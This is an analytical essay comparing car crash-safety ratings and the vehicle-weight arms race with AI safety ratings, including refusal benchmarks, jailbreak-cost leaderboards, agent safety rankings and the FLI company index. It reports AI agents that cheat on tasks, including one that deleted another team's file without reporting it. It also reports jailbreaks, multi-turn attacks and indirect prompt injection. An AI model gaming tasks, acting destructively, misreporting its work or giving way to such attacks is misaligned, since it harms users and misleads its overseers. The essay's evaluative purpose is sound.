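Economists call the result an arms race. Suppose two drivers who will later collide each choose between a light car and one that is 1,000 pounds heavier. If the cars weigh the same, each driver's risk of death is 10 in 10,000. If they don't, the risk is about 15 in 10,000 for the driver of the light car, following Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate, and perhaps 7 in 10,000 for the driver of the heavy one. The heavy car also costs more to buy and run, which each driver minds as much as an extra 1 in 10,000 risk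 of death. The table gives the first driver's total burden, and the second driver's is the same with the choices swapped.

| | Second driver buys light | Second driver buys heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver buys light** | 10 | 15 |
| **First driver buys heavy** | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The first driver is better off with the heavy car whatever the second driver does. The second driver reasons the same way, so both buy heavy cars and end up at 11, although both would be at 10 if they had bought light cars. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

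In this example, the race uses more money and fuel but causes no extra deaths, because the two heavy cars are evenly matched. Anderson and Auffhammer likewise expect that making all cars lighter might barely change total deaths. They compare the race to a stadium where everyone stands up and nobody sees better. But pedestrians and cyclists can't match the added weight. White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* counts them among the victims, along with people in smaller cars, when drivers replace cars with SUVs, vans and pickups.

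### What a rating that counted weight would do

In a December 2025 paper, Duong and Scott ask whether ratings that took weight into account would speed up this race. No such rating exists, so they work out how buyers respond to the existing IIHS award and then estimate what weight would be worth on the same scale.

Duong and Scott first had to separate the award's effect on sales from the appeal of the cars that win it. IIHS changes the requirements almost every year. For example, a car with poor headlights could win in 2017 but not in 2018, when IIHS began to require acceptable ones. Duong and Scott used new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, held each car's grades on the eight tests constant, and compared each model with itself in other years. They also controlled for how well each brand sold in each city and year. The remaining differences in sales mostly reflected IIHS's changes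 to the requirements.

They found that the award raises a model's sales by about 11 percent, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 25 percent. As a check, they applied earlier years' requirements to the same cars, and those had no clear effect on sales. The estimate is well below the 38 percent that Liu and colleagues found, and is less likely to include the effects of a redesign. It still includes the effect of any extra advertising by makers and dealers promoting the award.

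The next step was to compare the award with weight as protection. In Texas collisions between two vehicles, about 0.11 percent of the vehicles had a death. An extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised that probability by 0.034 percentage points, or 31 percent. This is less than Anderson and Auffhammer's 47 percent, perhaps because the cars were newer. A car with the award had a probability 0.018 points lower. (Duong and Scott describe this as a 160 percent reduction, which is impossible. Their own coefficients imply about 16 percent.)

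By these figures, 1,000 pounds is worth almost two awards. If buyers responded to a weight-adjusted rating as they do to the award, the rating would raise demand for a car that is 1,000 pounds heavier by:

11 percent × 0.034 / 0.018 ≈ 21 percent

That would come on top of the preference for big cars that buyers already have.

An arms race also requires buyers to want more weight as other people's cars get heavier. Duong and Scott therefore fitted a curved model of risk, in which extra weight protects more when the other vehicle is heavy. If the average car on the road weighed 3,800 pounds, the new rating would raise demand for a car by about 20 percent for each extra 1,000 pounds it weighed, rising to about 25 percent if the average were 4,300 pounds. Given how much the weights of cars on sale vary, they calculate that buyers would choose cars 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds added to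 the average car on the road.

The new cars would then stay heavier than the old ones they share the road with. Duong and Scott value the resulting deaths at $213 million a year. At their figure of $10.7 million per life, that is about 20 deaths a year, which is few compared with the 1,850 lives that Liu and colleagues thought a more detailed rating could save. If every car eventually became equally heavy, the extra deaths would mostly disappear. The lasting costs would be fuel, pollution and road wear, none of which is included in the $213 million.

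Even the 7-pound figure is uncertain. It combines several estimates and is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so the true figure could be zero. The calculation also assumes carmakers would keep supplying heavier models. Newer research, reported by Streetsblog USA (2025), found that weight above the average now adds little protection for a car's own occupants, because designers have made average-sized cars better at withstanding a collision with a big one. If so, an accurate rating would reward extra weight less than Duong and Scott assume.

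### When accuracy for the buyer harms other people

Their argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A rating that counted weight would more accurately predict buyers' chances of surviving a crash. But it would partly reward cars for shifting risk onto other people, and each buyer who chose a heavier car because of it would make the roads more dangerous for people in lighter ones. The current star ratings leave out this advantage of heavy cars, so makers have to earn stars with better structures, belts and air bags, which mostly protect one person without endangering another.

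The omission can mislead buyers of small cars into thinking that five stars mean the same protection in any car. The warnings to compare only cars of similar weight are accurate but easy to miss. This problem seems tolerable, since people can see how big a car is and many already choose large ones for safety.

Euro NCAP includes the danger a car poses to others in its score. Its moving-barrier crash test, added in 2020, is partly meant to assess whether large, heavy cars put people in smaller ones at significant risk (Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP?*). As with pedestrian scores, a maker that wants a high rating then has a reason to protect people other than its customers.

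Counting pedestrian protection in a car's overall safety rating works as long as buyers want a good rating for their own sake and protecting others costs little. Pedestrian protection met both conditions, at a cost of €27 to €47 a car. If most of the rating measured benefits to strangers, or if earning a good one made the car much more expensive or less useful, selfish buyers would have good reason to ignore it. A rating of AI models could have the same problem, because the harms they cause often fall on people other than the buyer.

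A French road safety group and a consumer magazine ranked cars by "citizenship", which covered occupant safety, pedestrian protection, emissions, weight and top speed. Such a ranking can help only buyers who already want to choose responsibly. For everyone else, Anderson and Auffhammer propose charging for the danger through a mileage tax that rises with a car's weight or a higher petrol tax. They put the total cost of the resulting deaths at about $1.08 per gallon of petrol.

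## Refusal tests for AI models: AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Refusal tests are the closest thing AI has to crash tests. Testers send a model thousands of requests that it should refuse and count how often it helps. Like Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests, refusal tests mostly measure protection for people other than the user, since someone who asks for help with a fraud or a poison wants the answer.

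For years there were many such tests but no standard one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Each developer reported results on its own narrow selection, so buyers couldn't compare models. To show what a common test would look like, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. One of the five, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It already suffers from grade compression. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks it as saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best models.

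### How AILuminate grades a model

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware, released AILuminate in December 2024. The first version, described in Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), covers twelve kinds of hazard. Five are physical: violent crime, sexual crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Another five are non-violent crime, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and breaches of copyright. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical or legal, for example), depend on the context.

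The official test has more than 12,000 prompts. MLCommons keeps them hidden, but developers can practise on a separate set. A developer that had the official prompts could train its model to refuse them without making it any safer on others. Carmakers have always known the exact barrier and speed used in crash tests, which is how Toyota came to build a RAV4 that was strong only on the driver's side. Hiding the prompts makes it harder to design to the test in this way, but it doesn't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

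Chance has little effect on a score based on 12,000 prompts. If a model gives a bad answer 2 percent of the time, the margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point. The grading is a bigger source of error. People would take far too long to read every answer from every model, so a group of other AI models is used to identify the answers that break the rules.

The grade depends mainly on how a model compares with a reference system, which MLCommons built from small open-weight models. The right-hand column shows an example in which the reference gives a bad answer 4 percent of the time.

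| Grade | Share of bad answers | If the reference has 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference's | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | half to one and a half times the reference's | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | one and a half to three times the reference's | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | more than three times the reference's | over 12% |

Like star ratings, these grades are easy to read but lose information. In the example, a model with 0.2 percent bad answers gets the same grade as one with 1.9 percent. Buyers also can't tell the absolute risk from the grade, because Good means only "about as good as the reference". As with NHTSA's fixed baseline, nearly every model will eventually earn a high grade unless MLCommons updates the reference.

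Excellent is the only grade with a fixed limit, which is about 12 bad answers to 12,000 prompts. The grading models must be very accurate to apply it. If they wrongly flagged half a percent of harmless answers, a model that gave no bad answers would still have 60 flagged and miss the top grade.

No model earned Excellent in the first results, which cover models that are now long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among those rated Very Good, while GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model were rated Good. OLMo, a research model that the Allen Institute for AI had not designed with safety in mind, was the only one rated Poor.

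The first version tested models with single messages and did not try to trick them. People who want something harmful often use a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. When MLCommons added jailbreaks in a draft benchmark in October 2025, text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The original test also doesn't penalize needless refusals, so a model that refused everything could earn the top grade.

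### Weighing refusals against usefulness

The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models on intelligence, speed and price, tries to correct that with its Safety Index. It launched the index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future*. The index combines five evaluations. Four (OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA) draw on public tests. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals.

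Needless refusals matter because the same knowledge can have good and bad uses. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety, gives the example of chemistry that could help someone make a weapon but also helps people teach or protect themselves. The Safety Index therefore tests models with both harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. It averages the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses and the percentage of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

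The choice of weight can change which model ranks first. The next table compares three imaginary models under three imaginary weights, using an ordinary weighted average.

| | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Refusals count for 50% | Refusals count for 75% | Refusals count for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 98% | 60% | 79.0 | 88.5 | 94.2 |
| Balanced model | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.3 | 90.5 |
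| Model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

The cautious model scores higher than the balanced one when refusals count for more than about 81 percent of the total. At 90 percent, a useless model scores within half a point of the balanced model. A formula that multiplied the two percentages instead of adding them would give the useless model a score of zero.

No single weighting of refusals against answers to harmless requests suits everyone. An office worker who never asks for anything dangerous benefits only from the answers, while a poisoner's potential victims care only about the refusals. A minimum refusal rate for the most dangerous requests, like Euro NCAP's minimum score for pedestrian protection, would stop a developer from offsetting weak safeguards by being helpful on other requests.

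Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child abuse, help with self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological slant because the right response is a matter of judgment, and privacy because so much depends on context. This narrow scope makes the scores easier to defend, but it excludes several of the harms that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

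It is harder to justify omitting malicious tool calls, in which a model takes a harmful action instead of giving a harmful answer. In introducing the index, Artificial Analysis cites recent incidents in which models did damage while persistently pursuing their goals. This can happen without anyone asking for anything harmful, so a model could refuse every dangerous request in the index and still do damage while carrying out a harmless one. Artificial Analysis plans to add tool calls later.

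Industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organisations, including the security firms Cisco and CrowdStrike and several model developers. These partners know what worries corporate customers, but some of them make products that the index could rate, and they had a say in what counts as safe. Carmakers had no such influence over Euro NCAP's first tests.

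The scores may soon be closer together. A separate rating, described on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, scores 17 models out of 100 and converts the scores to letter grades. The models ranked second to sixteenth all have a B, which covers scores from 65 to 79, so a buyer who looks only at the letters can't tell those 15 apart. The last model has a C.

### The price of defeating the safeguards

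A refusal rate gives all failures equal weight, although some take much more effort to produce than others. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures this effort directly. Its leaderboard, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

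Its testers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and published the results on 29 July 2026.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (testers found none) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (testers found none) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |

Dollars are a simple scale with a real unit, and a gap this wide can't be due to a few unlucky prompts. But the figures depend on FAR.AI's own tools. A skilled attacker could do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. It warns that the two best results are only evidence that those models withstood the attacks it ran, and don't certify that the models are safe.

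The results also undermine any claim by developers of weakly protected models that stronger safeguards are impossible or impractical. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against. The Volvo S40 similarly undermined claims that a four-star rating was out of reach. FAR.AI drew up a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that some developer already uses, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI, much as the Swedish road administration insisted on five-star rental cars.

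A rating of AI safeguards may do less for the public than a rating of cars. A driver who chooses a car with a strong passenger compartment is safer whatever anyone else buys. But if thousands of customers move from Grok to Claude, an attacker whom Claude refuses can still use Grok, so the danger to everyone else hardly changes. The public's protection therefore depends largely on whichever available, capable model has the weakest safeguards. A rating can still reduce the danger by embarrassing that model's developer into fixing it or by giving a government grounds to act.

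Publishing the ranking could also help attackers choose which model to use. That risk is probably small here, because anyone could have discovered Grok's weakness by spending $58.

### Testing what agents do

On the same day as the Safety Index, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers refusals as well as agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools). Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them.

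One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by meeting the literal requirements of a task without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios of this kind in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times.

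| Model | Chance that one attempt breaks chemical safeguards | Same for biological safeguards | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Other models cheated far more often, including Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Differences that large are informative, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, a range that extends nearly from GPT-6.2 Sol's rate to Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan at least gives margins of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

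The models' ranking depends on the hazard. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A single grade would have to average these two results. Ulurmak and Kurban argue for reporting them separately instead. NHTSA's officials also argued for separate results before the agency added an overall score.

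Two days later Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, published its own agent safety ranking, according to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests involving hacking, fraud and breaches of privacy from 180,000 real conversations between people and AI. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a computing environment cut off from the internet. Other models then judged whether the agent had really helped.

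The agents complied in about 15 percent of runs on average. The rate was 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2 percent for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Agents complied more often with requests for help with fraud (18.9 percent) than with hacking (11.6 percent). Those that began by using a tool complied in 26.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent for those that first replied in words. In 29.5 percent of cases, the agent took some action before refusing, and a test that checked only the final answer would have counted these cases as safe.

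Arena's repeated runs also show how misleading a single try can be. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3 percent of the requests, far more than its 44.2 percent rate for a single run. Yet if every run had been an independent gamble with a 44.2 percent chance, the figure would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.442)^5 ≈ 95 percent

The real figure is lower because the model's response depends heavily on the request. It refused nearly a third of the requests every time and must have helped with others on most tries. Nobody can tell from its average rate which requests those are, and someone planning a fraud can keep trying.

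Within three days at the start of December 2026, three organisations published safety comparisons that used different prompts, graders and models. Ulurmak and Kurban, whose searches ended that summer, found no protocol that covered several kinds of safety and that testers applied consistently to the leading models. American car buyers also have more than one set of ratings, but most would recognise the five-star rating, and AI has no equivalent yet.

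### The same request in different words

A crash test is useful because its result carries over to crashes that nobody has staged. For a refusal test to be useful in the same way, a model that passes on one wording of a request would at least have to pass on another.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording by writing each of 160 test cases in 20 ways and giving every version to 11 models, for a total of 35,200 responses. Each model's score varied by 5 to 20 points depending on the wording. Rival models often differ by less than that, so two testers could rank them in opposite orders by wording the same questions differently.

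Those models were small and are now old, and larger ones might be less sensitive to phrasing. Newer tests have found even bigger swings, although they changed more than the wording. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a study of 15 models, compared attacks that use one message with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.7 percent to 24.7 percent against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1 percent to 73.4 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. It changed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, rising for some and falling for others, so testers can't correct a single-message score by adding a fixed amount. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that interest doesn't explain why some success rates fell.

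*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's apparent safety depends on the testing method, the language, and whether the request involves text or images. Crash results vary too, as the Chevrolet Citations showed. NHTSA could reduce that kind of error by crashing more cars, but testing a model with more single-message prompts won't show how it behaves in a conversation.

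Results also depend on the attacker's skill, whereas the barrier in a crash test is equally hard for every car. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, an average of 133 times each. The average success rate of 2.8 percent therefore hides a large difference between this skilled minority and the typical participant, who never succeeded.

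### The missing physical theory

Stanovsky and colleagues think more careful testing would not solve the problem. In their view, crash tests work because a causal theory connects the test results to what happens on the road. Physics gives engineers good reason to believe that a car that protects its driver at one speed will also do so at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, which learn statistical patterns from text, so a tester who sees a model refuse 12,000 requests can't deduce how it will respond to the next one. They conclude that regulators should not treat benchmarks as proof of safety and should require human oversight where the stakes are high.

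They are right about the missing theory, but they overstate how secure crash tests are. Critics of the American test argue that carmakers have tuned belts and air bags to 35 mph at the expense of people in slower crashes. If so, physics doesn't guarantee, as it was supposed to, that a car that does well in the test will also protect people at lower speeds. The formulas behind the star ratings were also statistical curves fitted to injury data. The best reason to trust the early scores was Kahane's comparison of them with real deaths, in which even readings he couldn't fully explain had predictive value.

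A test can predict real outcomes without a complete theory behind it, if the test cases resemble real ones. Drug trials rely on this, because the patients in a trial resemble those who later take the drug. Arena makes its test more realistic by using requests from real conversations, which could work reasonably well for ordinary mistakes and casual misuse. This works much less well for determined attackers, who look for whatever the testers left out. Past requests are also a poor guide to what people will ask of models with new capabilities.

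Nobody has yet checked, as Kahane did for NCAP, whether AI models with poor safety scores are involved in more real harm than their share of use would predict. Unlike a car crash, a conversation that leads to a fraud leaves no physical evidence, and usually only the developer has a record of it. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no record.

Refusal is also only part of what determines harm. An answer to a dangerous request does damage only if it is correct, adds something the user could not easily find elsewhere, and leads the user to act. A very capable model that answers one in a thousand such requests could be more dangerous than a weak model that answers every question about pathogens but gets most of them wrong. A refusal score would still rate the capable model as far safer, much as a wall test leaves out the harm a heavy car does to a light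 one. A rating of danger would have to combine the strength of the safeguards with what the model can do when they fail.

### A product that changes after the test

A crash rating can stay valid for years, but frontier models change much faster than cars. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. AI testers can work faster than crash testers because they don't have to buy and crash cars, but a score from the spring may describe a model that few people still use by the autumn.

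A more awkward problem arises when a developer changes a product without renaming it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking, and Anthropic put it back on sale worldwide on 1 July after dealing with the jailbreak. A rating of the June release would have described safeguards that no longer existed in July. Anthropic also gave trusted organisations Claude Mythos, a version of the model without the safeguards. The filters around a model are as much a part of the product as a car's air bags, but the developer can replace them quickly.

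An AI developer can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas a carmaker that finds a weak pillar can strengthen only the cars it has yet to build, unless it recalls the others. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes a test of whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. After FAR.AI showed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, newer models and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted this far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Part of that improvement may come from designing to the test, but it still shows that developers can respond within months, while redesigning a car takes years. A developer could just as easily loosen its filters after a good rating, perhaps because customers had complained about refusals.

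Two customers may get different levels of safety from the same model on the same day. Cisco found that switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation by 45 percentage points. A software firm that turns reasoning off to save money sells its users a much less safe product than the version that earned the better score. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluations tied to a fixed version. A label for buyers would also need to give the date and the settings. Testers would have to repeat the test without warning, as Euro NCAP's members can when they buy a car anonymously from a dealer.

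Open-weight models raise the opposite difficulty. The published file never changes, but anyone can make an altered copy. FAR.AI found that further training can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and from proprietary models whose developers allow customers to train them. Artificial Analysis partly accounts for this by running open-weight models on its own machines without external filters, while it tests proprietary models through the developer's service, with whatever filters the developer uses. These conditions fairly represent what a motivated attacker would face at first. They may understate the safety of a company's product that adds good filters to an open-weight model, and they overstate the protection against an attacker who retrains the model. A car's owner can also remove the air bags, but the owner is then usually the one at risk.

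## The AI Safety Index: grading companies instead of products

A test of an AI model can be out of date within weeks, but the company that built the model changes more slowly. The *AI Safety Index* grades the companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine developers, up from six in the first edition in November 2024.

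### From documents to a letter grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
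| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, voluntary commitments, positions on new laws |

FLI's staff collect the evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

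Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count. FLI converts the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

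Anthropic's score shows how much that last step matters. The second calculation below gives existential safety half the total weight and splits the rest equally among the other five domains.

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Points | Equal weights | Half on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
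| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| **Overall** | | | **2.55** | **2.05** |

The new weights lower Anthropic's grade from a C+ to a C. Someone could reasonably prefer these weights if they think losing control of AI would be as bad as everything else on the list combined.

FLI's published score for Anthropic is 2.66 instead of 2.55 because FLI averages the reviewers' scores before converting them to letters, and it seems to round down when it converts them. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3), although 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7).

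Changing the weights hardly affects who comes first, since no company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. (OpenAI scores slightly higher in risk assessment, where both have a C+.) The order further down is less stable. If we drop the current harms domain and average the other grades, xAI moves from seventh place to fifth, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

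### The July 2026 grades

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

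The index doesn't have the grade compression of the American star ratings. FLI asks its reviewers to grade companies against a fixed idea of adequate safety instead of against each other, so the best company can still get a mediocre grade.

Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If five reviewers graded a domain, changing one reviewer's grade for OpenAI from a C to a B would have raised the domain average by 0.2 and the overall score by 0.03, enough for a C+. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers largely agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D.

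Four companies have a lower letter grade than in December 2025, and only Meta has a higher one. Changes to the index may explain some of this. FLI added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators belong to the current harms domain, which xAI failed after reports that people had used its model Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. xAI also didn't answer the survey, as it had for the previous editions.

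### Did a grade change anything?

It is hard to name a practice that a company changed because of its grade. FLI lists recent progress at six of the nine companies without attributing it to the index. Meta's more detailed safety framework is a plausible example, since Meta published it and its grade went up. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated their frameworks, and FLI points out that deadlines under American and European law were approaching.

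The companies have resisted the index on safety pledges, which its reviewers care about a great deal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing under certain conditions, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, two months after getting a C+ in the December edition, and got another C+ in July. One FLI reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges.

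A change like that can easily have little effect on an average of six domains. Euro NCAP guards against this with a minimum score for each area. If FLI capped the overall grade at one letter above the worst domain's grade, for example, Anthropic's D+ in existential safety would limit it to a C+, the grade it has now. A cap at the worst domain's grade would leave no company above a D+.

Expense and competitive risk probably matter as well. Carmakers responded to the small overlap test by adding a few millimetres of metal. An AI developer can publish a whistleblower policy at almost as little expense, but it could lose its lead if it pauses while its rivals continue. Even an effective index would presumably change the inexpensive, low-risk practices first.

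### Scoring the promises themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the non-profit research group SaferAI, examines one of FLI's six domains in much more detail. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent if it addresses the criterion but leaves important gaps, and 100 percent if it has almost no room for improvement. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than a commitment such as "we will".

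| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

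The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied the best provision from among the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those provisions is feasible, because at least one company has already adopted it.

None of the 12 companies had a real process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Unless a company defines that limit, outsiders can't tell when the company has exceeded it.

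Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can check the relevant passage. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Their scores depend on judgment too, but readers can challenge that judgment, which is difficult with FLI's confidential grades.

The two ratings agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, though the study puts them only one point apart. The study puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes concrete threats and contains firmer commitments, but FLI's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework higher. Some of this disagreement may be due to timing, since Google DeepMind has updated its framework. The two ratings are not really independent, because FLI uses SaferAI's list of indicators and much of its evidence.

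The study measures whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company scores well for setting a threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, even if the threshold is far too high. It may also break its commitments. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The draft of xAI's framework had set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. xAI removed those limits from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing the model.

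The law may encourage such vagueness. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise little, whereas a rating rewards them for promising a lot.

### Grades without a crash

Most of the index works roughly as Euro NCAP would have in 1997 if it had graded Rover on its published safety policy and its answers to a questionnaire instead of crash-testing its cars. The main exceptions are four benchmark indicators, including the HELM Safety tests, and the record of serious incidents. These are all in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score.

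FLI acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume they are telling the truth. It also often can't tell whether a company is careless or just secretive. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

Good policies are weak evidence of good practice. On whistleblowing, for example, the index's reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

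FLI has not shown that companies with better grades cause less harm, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assume better frameworks reduce risk. A check like Kahane's would be very difficult with only nine companies, and the catastrophes that worry FLI most have not happened, so the grades cannot be tested against them.

Comparing the grades with counts of ordinary harms would be a poor test of whether companies' policies reduce harm. The incident record is already part of the grade, so companies with more incidents would tend to have worse grades even if their policies made no difference. Companies with more users would also have more incidents. A fairer test would compare only the policy and governance grades from one edition with the harm per user over the following years, but hardly anyone keeps the records of harm this requires.

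### Danger before anything is on sale

Despite these weaknesses, there is good reason to grade the company, because refusal tests on released products come too late to address dangers that arise before release. A car can't hurt anyone while it is only a design, but an AI model can be dangerous as soon as its developer has trained it. Staff use it inside the company before any customer does, often with access to important systems. Someone could steal it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. If it helps to build its successor, mistakes may carry over into the next model.

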